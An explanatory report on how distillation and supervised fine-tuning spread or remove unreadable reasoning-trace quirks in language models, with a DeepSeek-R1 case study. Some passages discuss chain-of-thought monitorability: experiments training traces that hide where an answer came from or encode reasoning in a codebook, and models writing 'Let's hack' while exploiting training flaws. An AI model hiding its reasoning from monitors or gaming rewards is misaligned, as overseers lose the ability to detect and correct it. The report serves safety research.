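# Distillation and supervised data: do they spread or correct unreadable reasoning in language models?

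## What reasoning traces are and how supervised data enters training

A large language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Since 2024, several developers have released models that write out a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Many papers call this trace the chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-5* safety documentation says such models produce "a long internal chain of thought" first, and learn through training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Some developers show users only a summary of the trace.

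Suppose a model is asked how many muffins a bakery makes in a day if it makes 36 before noon and half that number after. Its trace might read "half of 36 is 18, and 36 plus 18 makes 54", and the answer is 54. A capable model could manage that without a trace, but on harder problems a trace can make a large difference. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) selected three kinds of puzzle, including calendar arithmetic, on which a small open model got fewer than 20% of answers right without a trace and more than 90% with one. Traces help because of the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a result from a late layer can get back to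 an early layer only if the model writes something down, so a long enough calculation has to pass through the text.

Two training methods shape that text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses finished examples, each with a question, a trace and an answer. At every position in an example, training raises the probability that the model gives to the next token, treating all tokens alike. A model fine-tuned on the muffin solution therefore learns the answer 54 and also learns to write "half of 36" rather than "36/2". If x is the question, z the trace and y the answer, SFT lowers −log π(z, y | x), where π is the probability that the model assigns to exactly that trace and answer.

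Outcome-reward reinforcement learning gives the model no examples to copy. The model writes its own attempts, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This process does not reward the wording of the trace. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the quantity that the method increases as π(y | x), the probability of the correct answer summed over every trace that could lead to it. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable reward.)

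*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first widely read example of a model whose reasoning style came from reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. The algorithm took the reward for each attempt, subtracted the average of the 16 and divided by their standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four attempts are right, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. That score applies to the whole attempt, so a clear derivation and a garbled one that reach the same answer are reinforced equally. DeepSeek-AI also added a reward for format, but it only required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags and did not restrict what the model wrote there.

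### Four kinds of trace quirk

A trace quirk is a recurring feature of a trace that ordinary human writing would not have. The four reported kinds are language mixing, compressed shorthand, repeated out-of-place words, and incoherent strings.

Language mixing is the best documented of these quirks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes combined English and Chinese within a single trace, so readers who didn't know Chinese couldn't follow all of it. DeepSeek-AI attributes this to the base model's training text, which was multilingual but mostly English and Chinese. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) followed models through their development, and reinforcement learning seems to be the main trigger. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that mixing is most likely when the question is in neither English nor Chinese, and that it increases with difficulty.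 Language mixing is also the quirk closest to ordinary human language, since bilingual people often switch languages mid-sentence. For that reason, Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether it counts as a departure from human language at all.

Compressed shorthand drops words and uses private jargon. Sullivan and Koller give an example of the style that users have nicknamed "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge. A programmer can probably work that out, but other readers may not. The example shows the models' prose style and does not come from a reasoning trace, but shorthand in traces causes the same problem.

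Out-of-place words are ordinary English words that appear far too often or in contexts where they don't fit. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), by the pseudonymous forum writer 1a3orn, collects cases from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Some of these words have a meaning that a reader can work out, such as "watchers" for the people who might be reading the trace, but others seem to have no meaning. 1a3orn reports that "marinade" appeared 8,344 times as often in o3's traces on science puzzles as in normal human text.

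An incoherent string retains no meaning. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found an extreme example while evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5, and Sullivan and Koller reprint it. It consists of short lines with stray quotation marks, including "Ear illusions." and "But forging above", followed by an announcement of the final code. When METR later examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it saw limited evidence that such non-standard language had become rarer.

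These kinds overlap. In one o3 passage that 1a3orn quotes, the words "vantage" and "illusions" first appear as odd word choices in a sentence about being tested, which then breaks down into repetitions of them. Reinforcement learning without supervised examples may not always make traces unreadable. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on scaling such training to a trillion parameters, the developers describe traces they selected from their own model as highly structured and readable, and say that these emerged without outside supervision of format.

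Habits of style do not by themselves make a reasoning trace unreadable. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the word "wait" suddenly became common at the points where the model reconsidered its work. In the published example, the model is partway through an equation with nested square roots when it writes "wait" several times and starts again from the first step. Some readers will find this tiresome, but people do much the same when they think aloud, and they are easy to follow. A student model can pick up this habit without its traces becoming less readable.

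Published measures do not always separate unreadable text from irrelevant text. *CLORE* (2026), a paper on making reasoning more efficient, uses three commercial models to estimate how much of a trace is "illegible or task-irrelevant". Under its instructions, this category includes corrupted text, garbled multilingual spans, and digressions unrelated to the problem, which can be perfectly readable. A lower score could therefore mean that a model produces less unreadable text, or only that it digresses less.

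### Readability, faithfulness and monitorability

A reasoning trace is readable if a person who knows the language and the subject can follow it. Many papers call this legibility. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade it from 0 to 4 and assume that the reader is whoever asked the question, so a fluent Chinese trace under an English question scores 0. A trace that is confused or explores dead ends can still score 4 if the reader can follow it. Other researchers score readability differently, some with human readers and some with a language model as judge. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, note that the definitions are inconsistent.

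Faithfulness is whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues observe that nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret what happens inside the network. Monitorability, a more practical notion, is how well a reader or a second, monitoring model can detect from the trace what the model is doing, especially whether it is misbehaving.

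An experiment by Liu and colleagues separates these properties. They fine-tuned an open model of 7 billion parameters on puzzles whose prompts gave the right answer. The example traces worked through each puzzle step by step as if the answer were unknown, and the model learned to write traces like them. Such a trace is readable but unfaithful by design, since the model had the answer before it started writing. A monitor could not tell from the trace whether the model solved the puzzle or took the answer from the prompt. If the trace also mentioned the answer in the prompt, the derivation would be no more faithful, but the monitor would have the information it needed.

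Real traces may often resemble that imagined one. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which models could use clues. When a model needed its trace to use a clue, the trace almost always held enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had done so. This is encouraging for hard tasks, where the model has to write out its reasoning, but much less so for easy ones.

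Conversely, a trace can be unreadable but still contain the reasoning behind the answer. Liu and colleagues trained another copy of the model on traces in which a fixed codebook replaced the numerals and the task's vocabulary. A reader without the codebook can't follow these traces, but they still contain all the logical steps. Emmons and colleagues score this separately as coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that the answer required. The Chinese trace that scores 0 for legibility can get full marks for coverage, because a translator could recover everything.

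### Teachers, students and points of entry

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In its simplest form, the teacher writes traces and answers, and the student is trained on them with SFT. The student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, not just the one it chose. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Developers usually distill models to cut costs. DeepSeek-AI, for example, distilled several smaller models from its work on DeepSeek-R1 so that more people could run a reasoning model with less energy.

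A student model trained only on a teacher's traces does not go through reinforcement learning. When a model is trained with reinforcement learning, supervised examples can enter its training at four points, and supervised mixing includes all four.

Developers can run a small round of SFT on chosen traces before reinforcement learning. This cold start sets the style of the model's first attempts. For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI collected thousands of cold-start examples with a conversational way of thinking. Developers can also run SFT between two stages of reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek-AI did for R1 with a mix of reasoning problems and other material.

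Supervised data can also enter training during or after reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, each update can combine the reward with a term for copying supplied text, or batches of supplied examples can alternate with batches of the model's own attempts. Afterward, a final round of SFT can overwrite the style the model has developed.

These positions differ in effect because later training can undo earlier training. The effects of a cold start must last through all the training that follows, which can be long. The reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, ran for 10,400 steps. Examples supplied during reinforcement learning influence the style for as long as they are included. A final round of SFT has no later reinforcement learning to undo its effects, but it could also disrupt skills that the model learned from the rewards.

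Who wrote the training examples matters at least as much as when they enter training. In supervised training, the model learns to copy text, which may come from people, another model, or the model itself. People wrote the worked solutions in GSM8K, the collection of school word problems on which Sullivan and Koller trained their small models. Human solutions are slow to produce, and DeepSeek-AI also objects that they tie a model to human ways of solving problems and shut out better ones. Fine-tuning on another model's text is a form of distillation. When the model writes its own examples, developers filter them. In rejection sampling, they generate many traces and keep only those that pass a test, usually a correct final answer. That test alone does not select for readability. *CLORE* tells its judges that a response with a correct answer can contain illegible reasoning, and a filter that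 checks only answers would pass such a response into the next round of training.

Training a model to copy text token by token could therefore either spread quirks or correct them, depending on the text. Does training a student on a quirky model's traces pass the quirks on? And does adding human-written or curated reasoning before, between, during or after stages of reinforcement learning remove them?

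Both answers matter to people who read traces to check on a model. Korbak and colleagues note that models exploiting a flaw in their training have written things like "Let's hack" in their traces, where a monitor can catch it. They also warn that outcome rewards may no longer favour legible text, especially as developers spend more computing power on this kind of training. If good examples reliably restore readable wording, developers already have a way to fix the problem. If distillation spreads the damage, garbled reasoning could turn up in models whose own developers never used reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues also caution that training which directly shapes a trace, for instance towards a certain style, might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. Curated examples might have the same effect, making traces easier to read but less informative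 to the person checking the model.

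## What the training objectives predict about style

Supervised fine-tuning scores every token in an example, so a student learns the teacher's style along with its method. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, a technique for distilling reasoning into smaller models, write the loss as one sum over the tokens of the trace and another over the tokens of the answer:

loss = −Σ log π(z_t | x, z_<t) − Σ log π(y_k | x, z, y_<k)

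As before, x is the question, z the trace and y the answer. The t-th token of the trace is z_t, and z_<t is everything before it. If an answer takes up five tokens and its trace several thousand, nearly all of the loss comes from the wording of the trace.

### What a filter leaves in the data

Let D be the distribution that the training examples come from, and π the student's distribution. Averaged over D, the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(D‖π), which is the average of log(D/π) over text drawn from D. This divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and it is zero only when they match. With enough capacity and data, the student therefore ends up writing in the style of the examples, including their odd habits.

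The standard recipe for distillation, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, is rejection sampling, which keeps only the teacher's traces that reach a correct answer. This filter doesn't alter the relative frequency of the traces that pass, so it can change how common a stylistic quirk is only if traces with the quirk are correct more or less often than those without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher mixes languages in 20% of its traces. It gets the right answer in 75% of the mixed traces and 70% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 traces:

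| Traces kept | Mixed | Clean | Share mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Correct answers only | 150 | 560 | 21.1% |
| Correct answers, after a detector removes 90% of the mixed traces | 15 | 560 | 2.6% |

The answer filter makes the data slightly worse, and the detector does nearly all of the cleaning. A student that matches the final dataset will mix languages in 2.6% of its traces. Switches from English to Chinese are easy to detect, but a detector for private shorthand or out-of-place words would probably miss more.

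Even a filter that examines the reasoning may not select for readability. *HEAL* filters traces that the teacher generated after being given a hint. It flags steps to which the teacher assigns low probability but which leave little uncertainty about the answer, a sign that the trace has jumped to a known result. It then discards the traces that show this most strongly, for example the top 20%. The teacher would assign high probability to a word it uses habitually, so this filter wouldn't tend to remove traces for containing it.

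Sullivan and Koller prove more generally that supervised training on a fixed dataset keeps language drift below a finite ceiling. They define drift as KL(H‖π), averaged over prompts, where H is the distribution of human text and π is the model's distribution. The ceiling depends on the dataset and can be very high if the dataset is full of garbled traces. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that a model distilled from a teacher with an odd style will stay close to human text.

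### How far a reward can amplify a quirk

Sullivan and Koller also prove that outcome-reward reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. Because the reward ignores the trace, the trace's wording can move arbitrarily far from human text without reducing the reward. Dymetman (2026) makes a related point about right-or-wrong rewards in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. A model that always gives the same garbled but correct solution gets the same reward as one that writes a variety of readable correct ones. Both results show that these rewards allow drift, but not that drift will happen.

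Many developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that reinforcement learning started from, though some leave it out. Training then maximises

average reward − β KL(π‖ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Dymetman shows that this quantity equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), with

π*(z, y | x) = ref(z, y | x) · exp(r/β) / Z

Here r is the reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since a KL divergence can't be negative, the best possible policy is π*. It raises the probability of every correct attempt relative to every wrong one by the same factor, w = exp(1/β), regardless of how the attempt is written. The penalty also restores a limit on drift, which by Sullivan and Koller's measure exceeds the reference model's by at most 1/β at the optimum.

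From this formula it is possible to work out how much a quirk can spread on a single prompt. Let q be the share of the reference model's traces that have the quirk, a the success rate of those traces, and b the success rate of the clean ones. At the optimum, the quirky traces have total weight q(1 − a + aw), and the clean ones have (1 − q)(1 − b + bw). Training has therefore multiplied the odds of quirky against clean by

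(1 + a(w − 1)) / (1 + b(w − 1))

If quirky traces succeed more often, this factor is above 1. It rises as β shrinks but never exceeds a/b, the ratio of the two success rates. If they succeed less often, the factor is below 1 and the quirk becomes rarer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the general version for any yes-or-no feature of a response and apply it to models that agree with users' false beliefs.

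In the language-mixing example, the ratio is 75/70, or 1.07, so a model that starts reinforcement learning with 2.6% mixed traces could reach at most 2.8%. On a hard prompt where mixed traces succeed 10% of the time and clean ones 2%, the limit is 5, which could raise the share from 2.6% to about 11.8%. A detector that caught only half of the mixed traces, instead of 90%, would have left the same share. Training comes closer to the limit when the penalty is weaker. The factor is 1.45 when β is 0.5 and 4.99 when β is 0.1.

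As β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference model restricted to correct outputs, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Rejection sampling on correct answers produces the same distribution. In the ideal case, a round of reinforcement learning with a weak penalty therefore has the same effect on style as a round of training on filtered samples.

The limit a/b doesn't contain β, so it also covers methods that change the effective strength of the penalty from one prompt to the next, such as GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, expresses GRPO's optimal policy through the right-or-wrong reward and the success statistics of earlier policies. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) works out another case, in which the model earns the reward if at least one of k attempts succeeds. With k = 4, the effective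 β is about a third of the nominal value on a prompt that the trained model solves 10% of the time, and 250 times the nominal value on a prompt that it solves 90% of the time. Hard prompts therefore come closest to the limit, and on them a small difference in success can also produce a large ratio.

Real training departs from this illustration in several ways, one of which is that it uses small samples. If 2.6% of attempts are mixed, a group of 16 has about a two-in-three chance of containing no mixed attempts. But if the only correct attempt on a hard prompt happens to be mixed, it scores about +3.9 under DeepSeek's scheme, compared with +1.7 for each correct attempt when four succeed. Training could therefore reinforce mixing by chance, even if mixing does nothing for accuracy.

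Habits can also spread across prompts, because the same weights produce every trace. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) group attempts into strategies whose members become more or less likely together during training. If the reward attaches to a whole strategy, the odds grow by a factor of exp((a − b)/β), which increases without limit as β shrinks. With β at 0.01, the five-point gap in the language-mixing example would multiply the odds by 148 instead of 1.07. Huang and colleagues prove that a large enough gap puts nearly all the probability on a single strategy, despite the KL penalty. Their strategies correspond to methods of solution, though, so applying the result to writing styles is a guess.

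Traces often get longer during reinforcement learning, which *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) interprets as genuine learning. A longer trace has more places for a quirk to appear. If each 1,000 tokens has a 2% chance of containing one, about 18% of 10,000-token traces will contain at least one. A token limit, however, favours shorthand, because a terse trace is more likely to finish before the cut-off.

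Real optimisers don't reach π*. Dymetman demonstrates this with a toy model that writes three-token sequences, where 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model is too simple to represent π*, and with β at 0.1 it puts 97% of its probability on a single correct sequence. If that sequence were quirky, the limit a/b would be no protection. π* should also keep the reference model's mix of correct answers exactly as it was. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how far several penalties let that mix move. The standard penalties either lost accuracy or moved the mix further than the paper's new penalty did.

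Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. They conclude that developers may have to accept less readable traces to keep improving their most capable models. The proof doesn't fully support this conclusion, because their measure covers the trace and the answer together. A model can count as having drifted if its traces stay the same but it gives the right answer a higher probability. They acknowledge this, and reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model with human-like traces would be attaching right answers to wrong reasoning. But a correct, readable proof would also count as drift on such a problem, because people rarely write one.

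### Copying the teacher's text or scoring the student's

*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) separates two choices in distillation that are easy to confuse: which model writes the text, and which direction of KL divergence is minimised. Training the student to copy the teacher's text minimises forward KL, KL(T‖π), where T is the teacher and π is the student. This averages over what the teacher would write. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text, can use either direction, but it usually minimises reverse KL, KL(π‖T), which averages over what the student writes.

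The direction of the KL divergence matters a great deal for rare quirks. Suppose that in some contexts the teacher writes "marinade" 1% of the time, while the student gives the word a probability of one in a million. Forward KL is then about 0.08, and it grows without limit as the student's probability approaches zero. Reverse KL is about 0.01 and can't rise much further, however small the student's probability becomes. Both reach zero only when the student also writes "marinade" 1% of the time. With limited training, though, copying the teacher's text pushes the student strongly toward the word, while on-policy training pushes it very little.

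If the student has the habit and the teacher doesn't, the penalties swap. The student's stray "marinade" now adds 0.08 to reverse KL and only 0.01 to forward KL. On-policy distillation from a clean teacher should therefore remove a rare quirk better than supervised training on the same teacher's text. This matters when choosing a repair, because supervised examples are the more common way to clean up a model.

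Two features of on-policy distillation make it even less likely to pass on rare quirks. First, the student may never produce the contexts in which the teacher goes wrong. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes that reverse KL ignores teacher habits that don't come up in the student's own outputs. If a teacher becomes incoherent only after 20,000 tokens of its own peculiar prose, the student may never encounter that incoherence in training. Second, practical versions approximate the divergence between the two models. *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) compares them on the teacher's most probable tokens and pools all the others in one bucket, so a quirk in that bucket is indistinguishable from any other unlikely token.

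On-policy distillation could amplify a teacher's common quirks. *MiniLLM* (2023), an early paper on distillation with reverse KL, describes a student that keeps the teacher's major patterns and ignores the minor ones. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) warns that the student may concentrate too heavily on some of the patterns it keeps. If the teacher mixes languages in most of its traces, for example, the student could do so even more often. On-policy distillation also gives the developer less control than training on finished text, because a detector can screen each finished trace but not the teacher's token probabilities.

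### Three explanations of drift

We can predict from the loss functions how a quirk spreads once it exists, but whether developers can remove it without losing accuracy depends on why the model writes that way. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, gives three possible explanations: the odd text is a training artefact, a set of leftover tokens, or a useful code. These explanations imply different results when a developer cleans the traces and trains on them again.

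If the unreadable text is an artefact, it is noise caused by unstable training and does not help the model reason. Deleting it should do little harm, and a student model trained on the cleaned traces should do at least as well as one trained on the originals. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) provides some support. Several of its training runs on mathematics, especially those that sampled words at a high temperature (more randomly), produced high accuracy alongside nonsensical tokens with no apparent function. If this explanation is right, the noise could return in later reinforcement learning that uses the same settings.

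Sullivan and Koller propose a similar hypothesis, that drift is a side effect of tasks that force a model to discover new behaviour. In their tests on small models, reinforcement learning made traces harder to follow than supervised training did in two models that had to learn the task almost from nothing. It made no real difference in a third, which could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. These results fit the hypothesis, but with only three models and one dataset, they are suggestive at best.

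Caleb Biddulph's forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes how leftover tokens can arise. Early in training, a model may gain from writing out its steps. Later it learns to find the answer without them, so the steps no longer correlate with reward, and training neither reinforces nor removes them. Whatever pattern exists when training converges remains. Although these tokens don't help produce the answer, deleting them from a finished model's trace could lower accuracy just because the text becomes unfamiliar to the model. In one test reported in the post, a loan-application model's score fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when it had to answer immediately, and Biddulph thinks the unfamiliar context was the cause. Retraining on traces without the tokens should undo most of such a loss.

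Jose uses the same name for a slightly different idea, that the words mean nothing but each one gives the network another pass in which to compute. Biddulph objects to the name because "vestigial" implies useless. If Jose is right, cleaned traces would lack some computation that retraining might not replace. Biddulph suggests comparing two changes to the traces, deleting the odd tokens and replacing them with dots. If the student did well with dots and badly without them, the benefit would come from the extra passes.

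The remaining explanation is that the odd text is a compact code for real reasoning. If so, deleting it would remove reasoning steps, and a student model trained on the edited text should lose accuracy, probably most on hard questions. Rewriting the code in full sentences would preserve the steps only if the rewriter understood them. Later reinforcement learning should bring the code back wherever it increases reward, for instance under a tight token limit.

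Models can learn such codes. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trained a model to reason in invented tokens, and cutting its reasoning off after 32 of them lowered its accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) rewarded short traces and got a telegraphic style, with phrases such as "cosine even, sine odd" that a mathematician can still read. Connecting words like "but" became rarer, then returned when training switched back to accuracy. In both cases, however, the training was designed to encourage brevity, and an ordinary outcome reward has no term for that.

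Jose tried to tell the explanations apart with QwQ, an open reasoning model. He cut each trace where it became illegible and made the model answer from the legible part. Wrong answers rose by 36%, which he took as evidence that the model uses the illegible text. A commenter pointed out that the cut also removes any sensible reasoning that comes later. Jose repeated the test with smaller chunks and got similar results, but he still discarded everything after the cut, so the objection partly stands. He also found almost no correlation between legibility and correctness across repeated attempts at the same question (r = 0.061). This is evidence against the idea that the illegible text is a code that works better than ordinary language, and Jose also thinks that idea is unlikely.

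The commenter proposed a better test. He would remove the illegible content, retrain the model on what remains, and measure how much accuracy it loses. He gave a 90% probability that accuracy would drop by no more than 3% for any model in Jose's study. Jose expected a larger drop for traces as garbled as those of OpenAI's o3, because even a capable editor would struggle to tell which words matter. The paraphrase experiments they both had in mind use the same approach with rewritten traces.

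Different explanations could also hold for the same model at different points in training. The participants in the temperature experiments suggest that a model might learn to use its nonsense tokens over a longer training run. One reader expected this by default, since making some use of the tokens earns at least as much reward as ignoring them. If so, cleaning a model's traces early would do almost no harm, but the harm would grow the longer reinforcement learning had gone on.

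## DeepSeek-R1: cleaning up a model trained by reinforcement alone

To build DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI cleaned a model's traces and trained on them again. It was trying to make a better product, so its records cover only some of what a controlled experiment would test. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature* updated a January 2025 preprint and added supplementary material. The supplement explains where the training traces came from, so R1 is one of the few reasoning models whose supervised data readers can follow back to its source.

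### What R1-Zero learned to write

R1-Zero and R1 both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek-AI trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek-AI says it did not add such text on purpose.

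R1-Zero went straight from this base to reinforcement learning, with rewards only for accuracy and format. The prompt template asked for reasoning and then an answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers left out any instruction to reflect or to use a particular strategy because they wanted to see what the model would do by itself. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

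The model's vocabulary also changed. DeepSeek-AI counted ten words associated with reflection, including "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. These words don't hinder a reader, but the rewards did not target any of them, so their increase shows how far outcome rewards can shift word frequencies.

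The penalty for moving away from a reference model probably did little to keep the wording from changing. In its smaller, 32-billion-parameter replication of R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI set the penalty's strength, β, to 0.001. Sullivan and Koller's limit on extra drift, 1/β, is then 1,000, which is very loose. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, because a model that trains for thousands of steps may need to move a long way from its starting point. Each replacement allows the same amount of drift again.

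DeepSeek-AI names two faults in R1-Zero, poor readability and language mixing, but gives no rate for either. According to the supplement, R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person altogether, and after its trace it gave only the final answer, without a written solution that a user could follow.

### Making the cold-start traces

DeepSeek-AI began the repair with what it calls "human-friendly" data. Most of the reasoning in that data appears to have come from R1-Zero.

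The developers gathered thousands of varied prompts and had R1-Zero write several traces for each, at a temperature of 1.0. They kept traces with a correct final answer and a readable format. A mathematics program checked the answers, and simple rules rejected traces that repeated themselves or mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base, then refined the wording of the remaining traces. Its prompt addressed language mixing with the instruction "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." DeepSeek-V3 also turned each trace into a short, clean solution for the user, and was instructed not to add reasoning that wasn't in the trace.

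Human annotators rewrote some traces in a natural, conversational style. A language model then used these before-and-after pairs as examples to rewrite more traces, and annotators checked all of its rewrites. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't state how many traces people rewrote by hand. An earlier passage in the paper lists other ways the developers explored of collecting data, such as prompting models for long answers with reflection and verification. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an outside study of the model, notes that the exact composition of the cold-start set remains unknown.

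So the model with the bad style supplied the reasoning, another model supplied much of the wording, and people supplied examples and a final check. DeepSeek-AI had a reason not to train on solutions written by people instead. It argues that these often leave out the reflection and checking that make long traces work.

DeepSeek-V3 could translate and rewrite R1-Zero's traces well enough to pass a human check, which is weak evidence against the idea that R1-Zero wrote in a private code. It is weak because the filters had already removed the traces that were hardest to read, and because DeepSeek-V3 may have learned the style already. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes distilling reasoning into it from a model in the R1 series. The developers were also unsure what the cleanup might discard, and they acknowledge in the supplement that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have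 potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors".

DeepSeek-AI chose cold-start traces written in the first person because users find a trace more engaging when it resembles a person thinking, and R1 says "I" more often than R1-Zero did. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and attributes the vivid style to choices by its engineers. One of the published training examples, a problem about minimising a sum of square roots, opens with "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem", then later breaks off with "Wait, that seems too simplified" and goes back over its steps. The trace is easy to read, but its chatty tone isn't evidence that it reflects how the model reached its answer, because the developers selected for that tone.

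The developers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the finished traces for two or three epochs (passes through the data) and called the resulting model Dev1. Because they started from the base model instead of R1-Zero, R1 could pick up R1-Zero's habits only through the text it was trained on.

### A reward for staying in one language

Next came a round of reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's, with one extra reward. This language-consistency reward is

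R_language = (words of the trace in the target language) / (all words of the trace)

If a 1,000-word trace answering an English question contains 100 Chinese words, its language consistency reward is 0.9. DeepSeek-AI adds this to the accuracy reward, so the total is 1.9 if the answer is right, compared with 2.0 for a correct trace entirely in English.

A tenth of a point sounds negligible, but the algorithm scores each attempt relative to the others at the same question. Take a group of 16 in which one trace is mixed, with 10% of its words in Chinese, and the other 15 are clean:

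| Outcome of the 16 attempts | Score of the mixed trace | Score of each clean trace |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | −3.9 | +0.26 |
| All wrong | −3.9 | +0.26 |
| Only the mixed trace correct | +3.9 | −0.26 |

When the answers are all correct or all wrong, only the language reward separates the attempts, and dividing by the group's small standard deviation turns a difference of a tenth of a point into a strong penalty for mixing languages. When the mixed trace is the only correct one, it scores +3.9, the same as it would without the language reward. The reward is therefore weakest on the hard prompts where mixing could spread the most, though its effect on easier prompts may still carry over to them.

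The formula also covers only one of the four kinds of quirk. An English trace full of stray uses of "marinade", or of private shorthand made of English words, still earns the full reward because every word is English.

In a supplementary experiment, DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the R1 project's small distilled models, by reinforcement learning with and without the language consistency reward. Language consistency gradually worsened during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark was about the same in both cases, but accuracy on the coding benchmark was slightly lower with the reward. The developers accepted this loss because people prefer the more readable output. *DeepSeek-R1* plots the results but does not give them as numbers.

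The run without the reward is evidence on whether supervised data can fix a quirk in a model's traces. The 7-billion-parameter model had learned its style from curated traces, but it began mixing languages again during reinforcement learning. The supplement is inconsistent about which traces these were, since the passage on the experiment mentions R1's cold-start data, while the training details for the distilled models give the larger set of 800,000 examples. DeepSeek-AI had filtered both sets for mixed languages, so in either case, clean examples before reinforcement learning did not keep the model in one language afterwards. The passage on the experiment also implies that R1 mixed languages during reinforcement learning, despite its cold start.

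The run with the reward is less informative because the reward directly encourages the use of English words, which is also the measure of success. DeepSeek-AI doesn't report whether readers found the traces easier to follow, and the experiment covers only one small model. These curves also don't show whether the slight loss in coding occurs because mixing languages helps a little with code or because a second objective interferes with the first.

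### Starting again from the base model

DeepSeek-AI describes the output of Dev2, the model that came out of this stage, as "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", even though Dev2 had been through both the cold start and the language reward. The developers used it only to generate text. It wrote several answers to each of a large set of reasoning prompts, and they kept the correct ones. Where a simple rule couldn't decide whether an answer was correct, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the reference answer. The developers also discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

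That left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 on other tasks, such as writing, factual questions and translation, reusing parts of DeepSeek-V3's training data. For some of these tasks, DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a reasoning trace before answering, following guidelines to use short paragraphs and a conversational tone, and annotators checked the results for accuracy. The final set contains 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens. Almost half are mathematics and about a quarter are code.

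The developers then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on this set to produce Dev3, a restart from the base model that Marjanović and colleagues also point out. Any odd habits Dev2 had picked up from reinforcement learning could therefore reach Dev3 only through text that had passed the filters. In effect, Dev3 was distilled from an earlier version of R1.

The filters were much cruder than the cold-start procedure. DeepSeek-AI doesn't describe any rewriting of the 600,000 reasoning traces, by people or by DeepSeek-V3. It removed whole traces based on language, layout and correctness, and none of these criteria covered word choice or shorthand. A quirk the filters missed would therefore have passed from Dev2 to Dev3 roughly in proportion to how often it occurred. These traces also made up most of the supervised reasoning data, since the carefully edited cold-start set had only thousands of examples.

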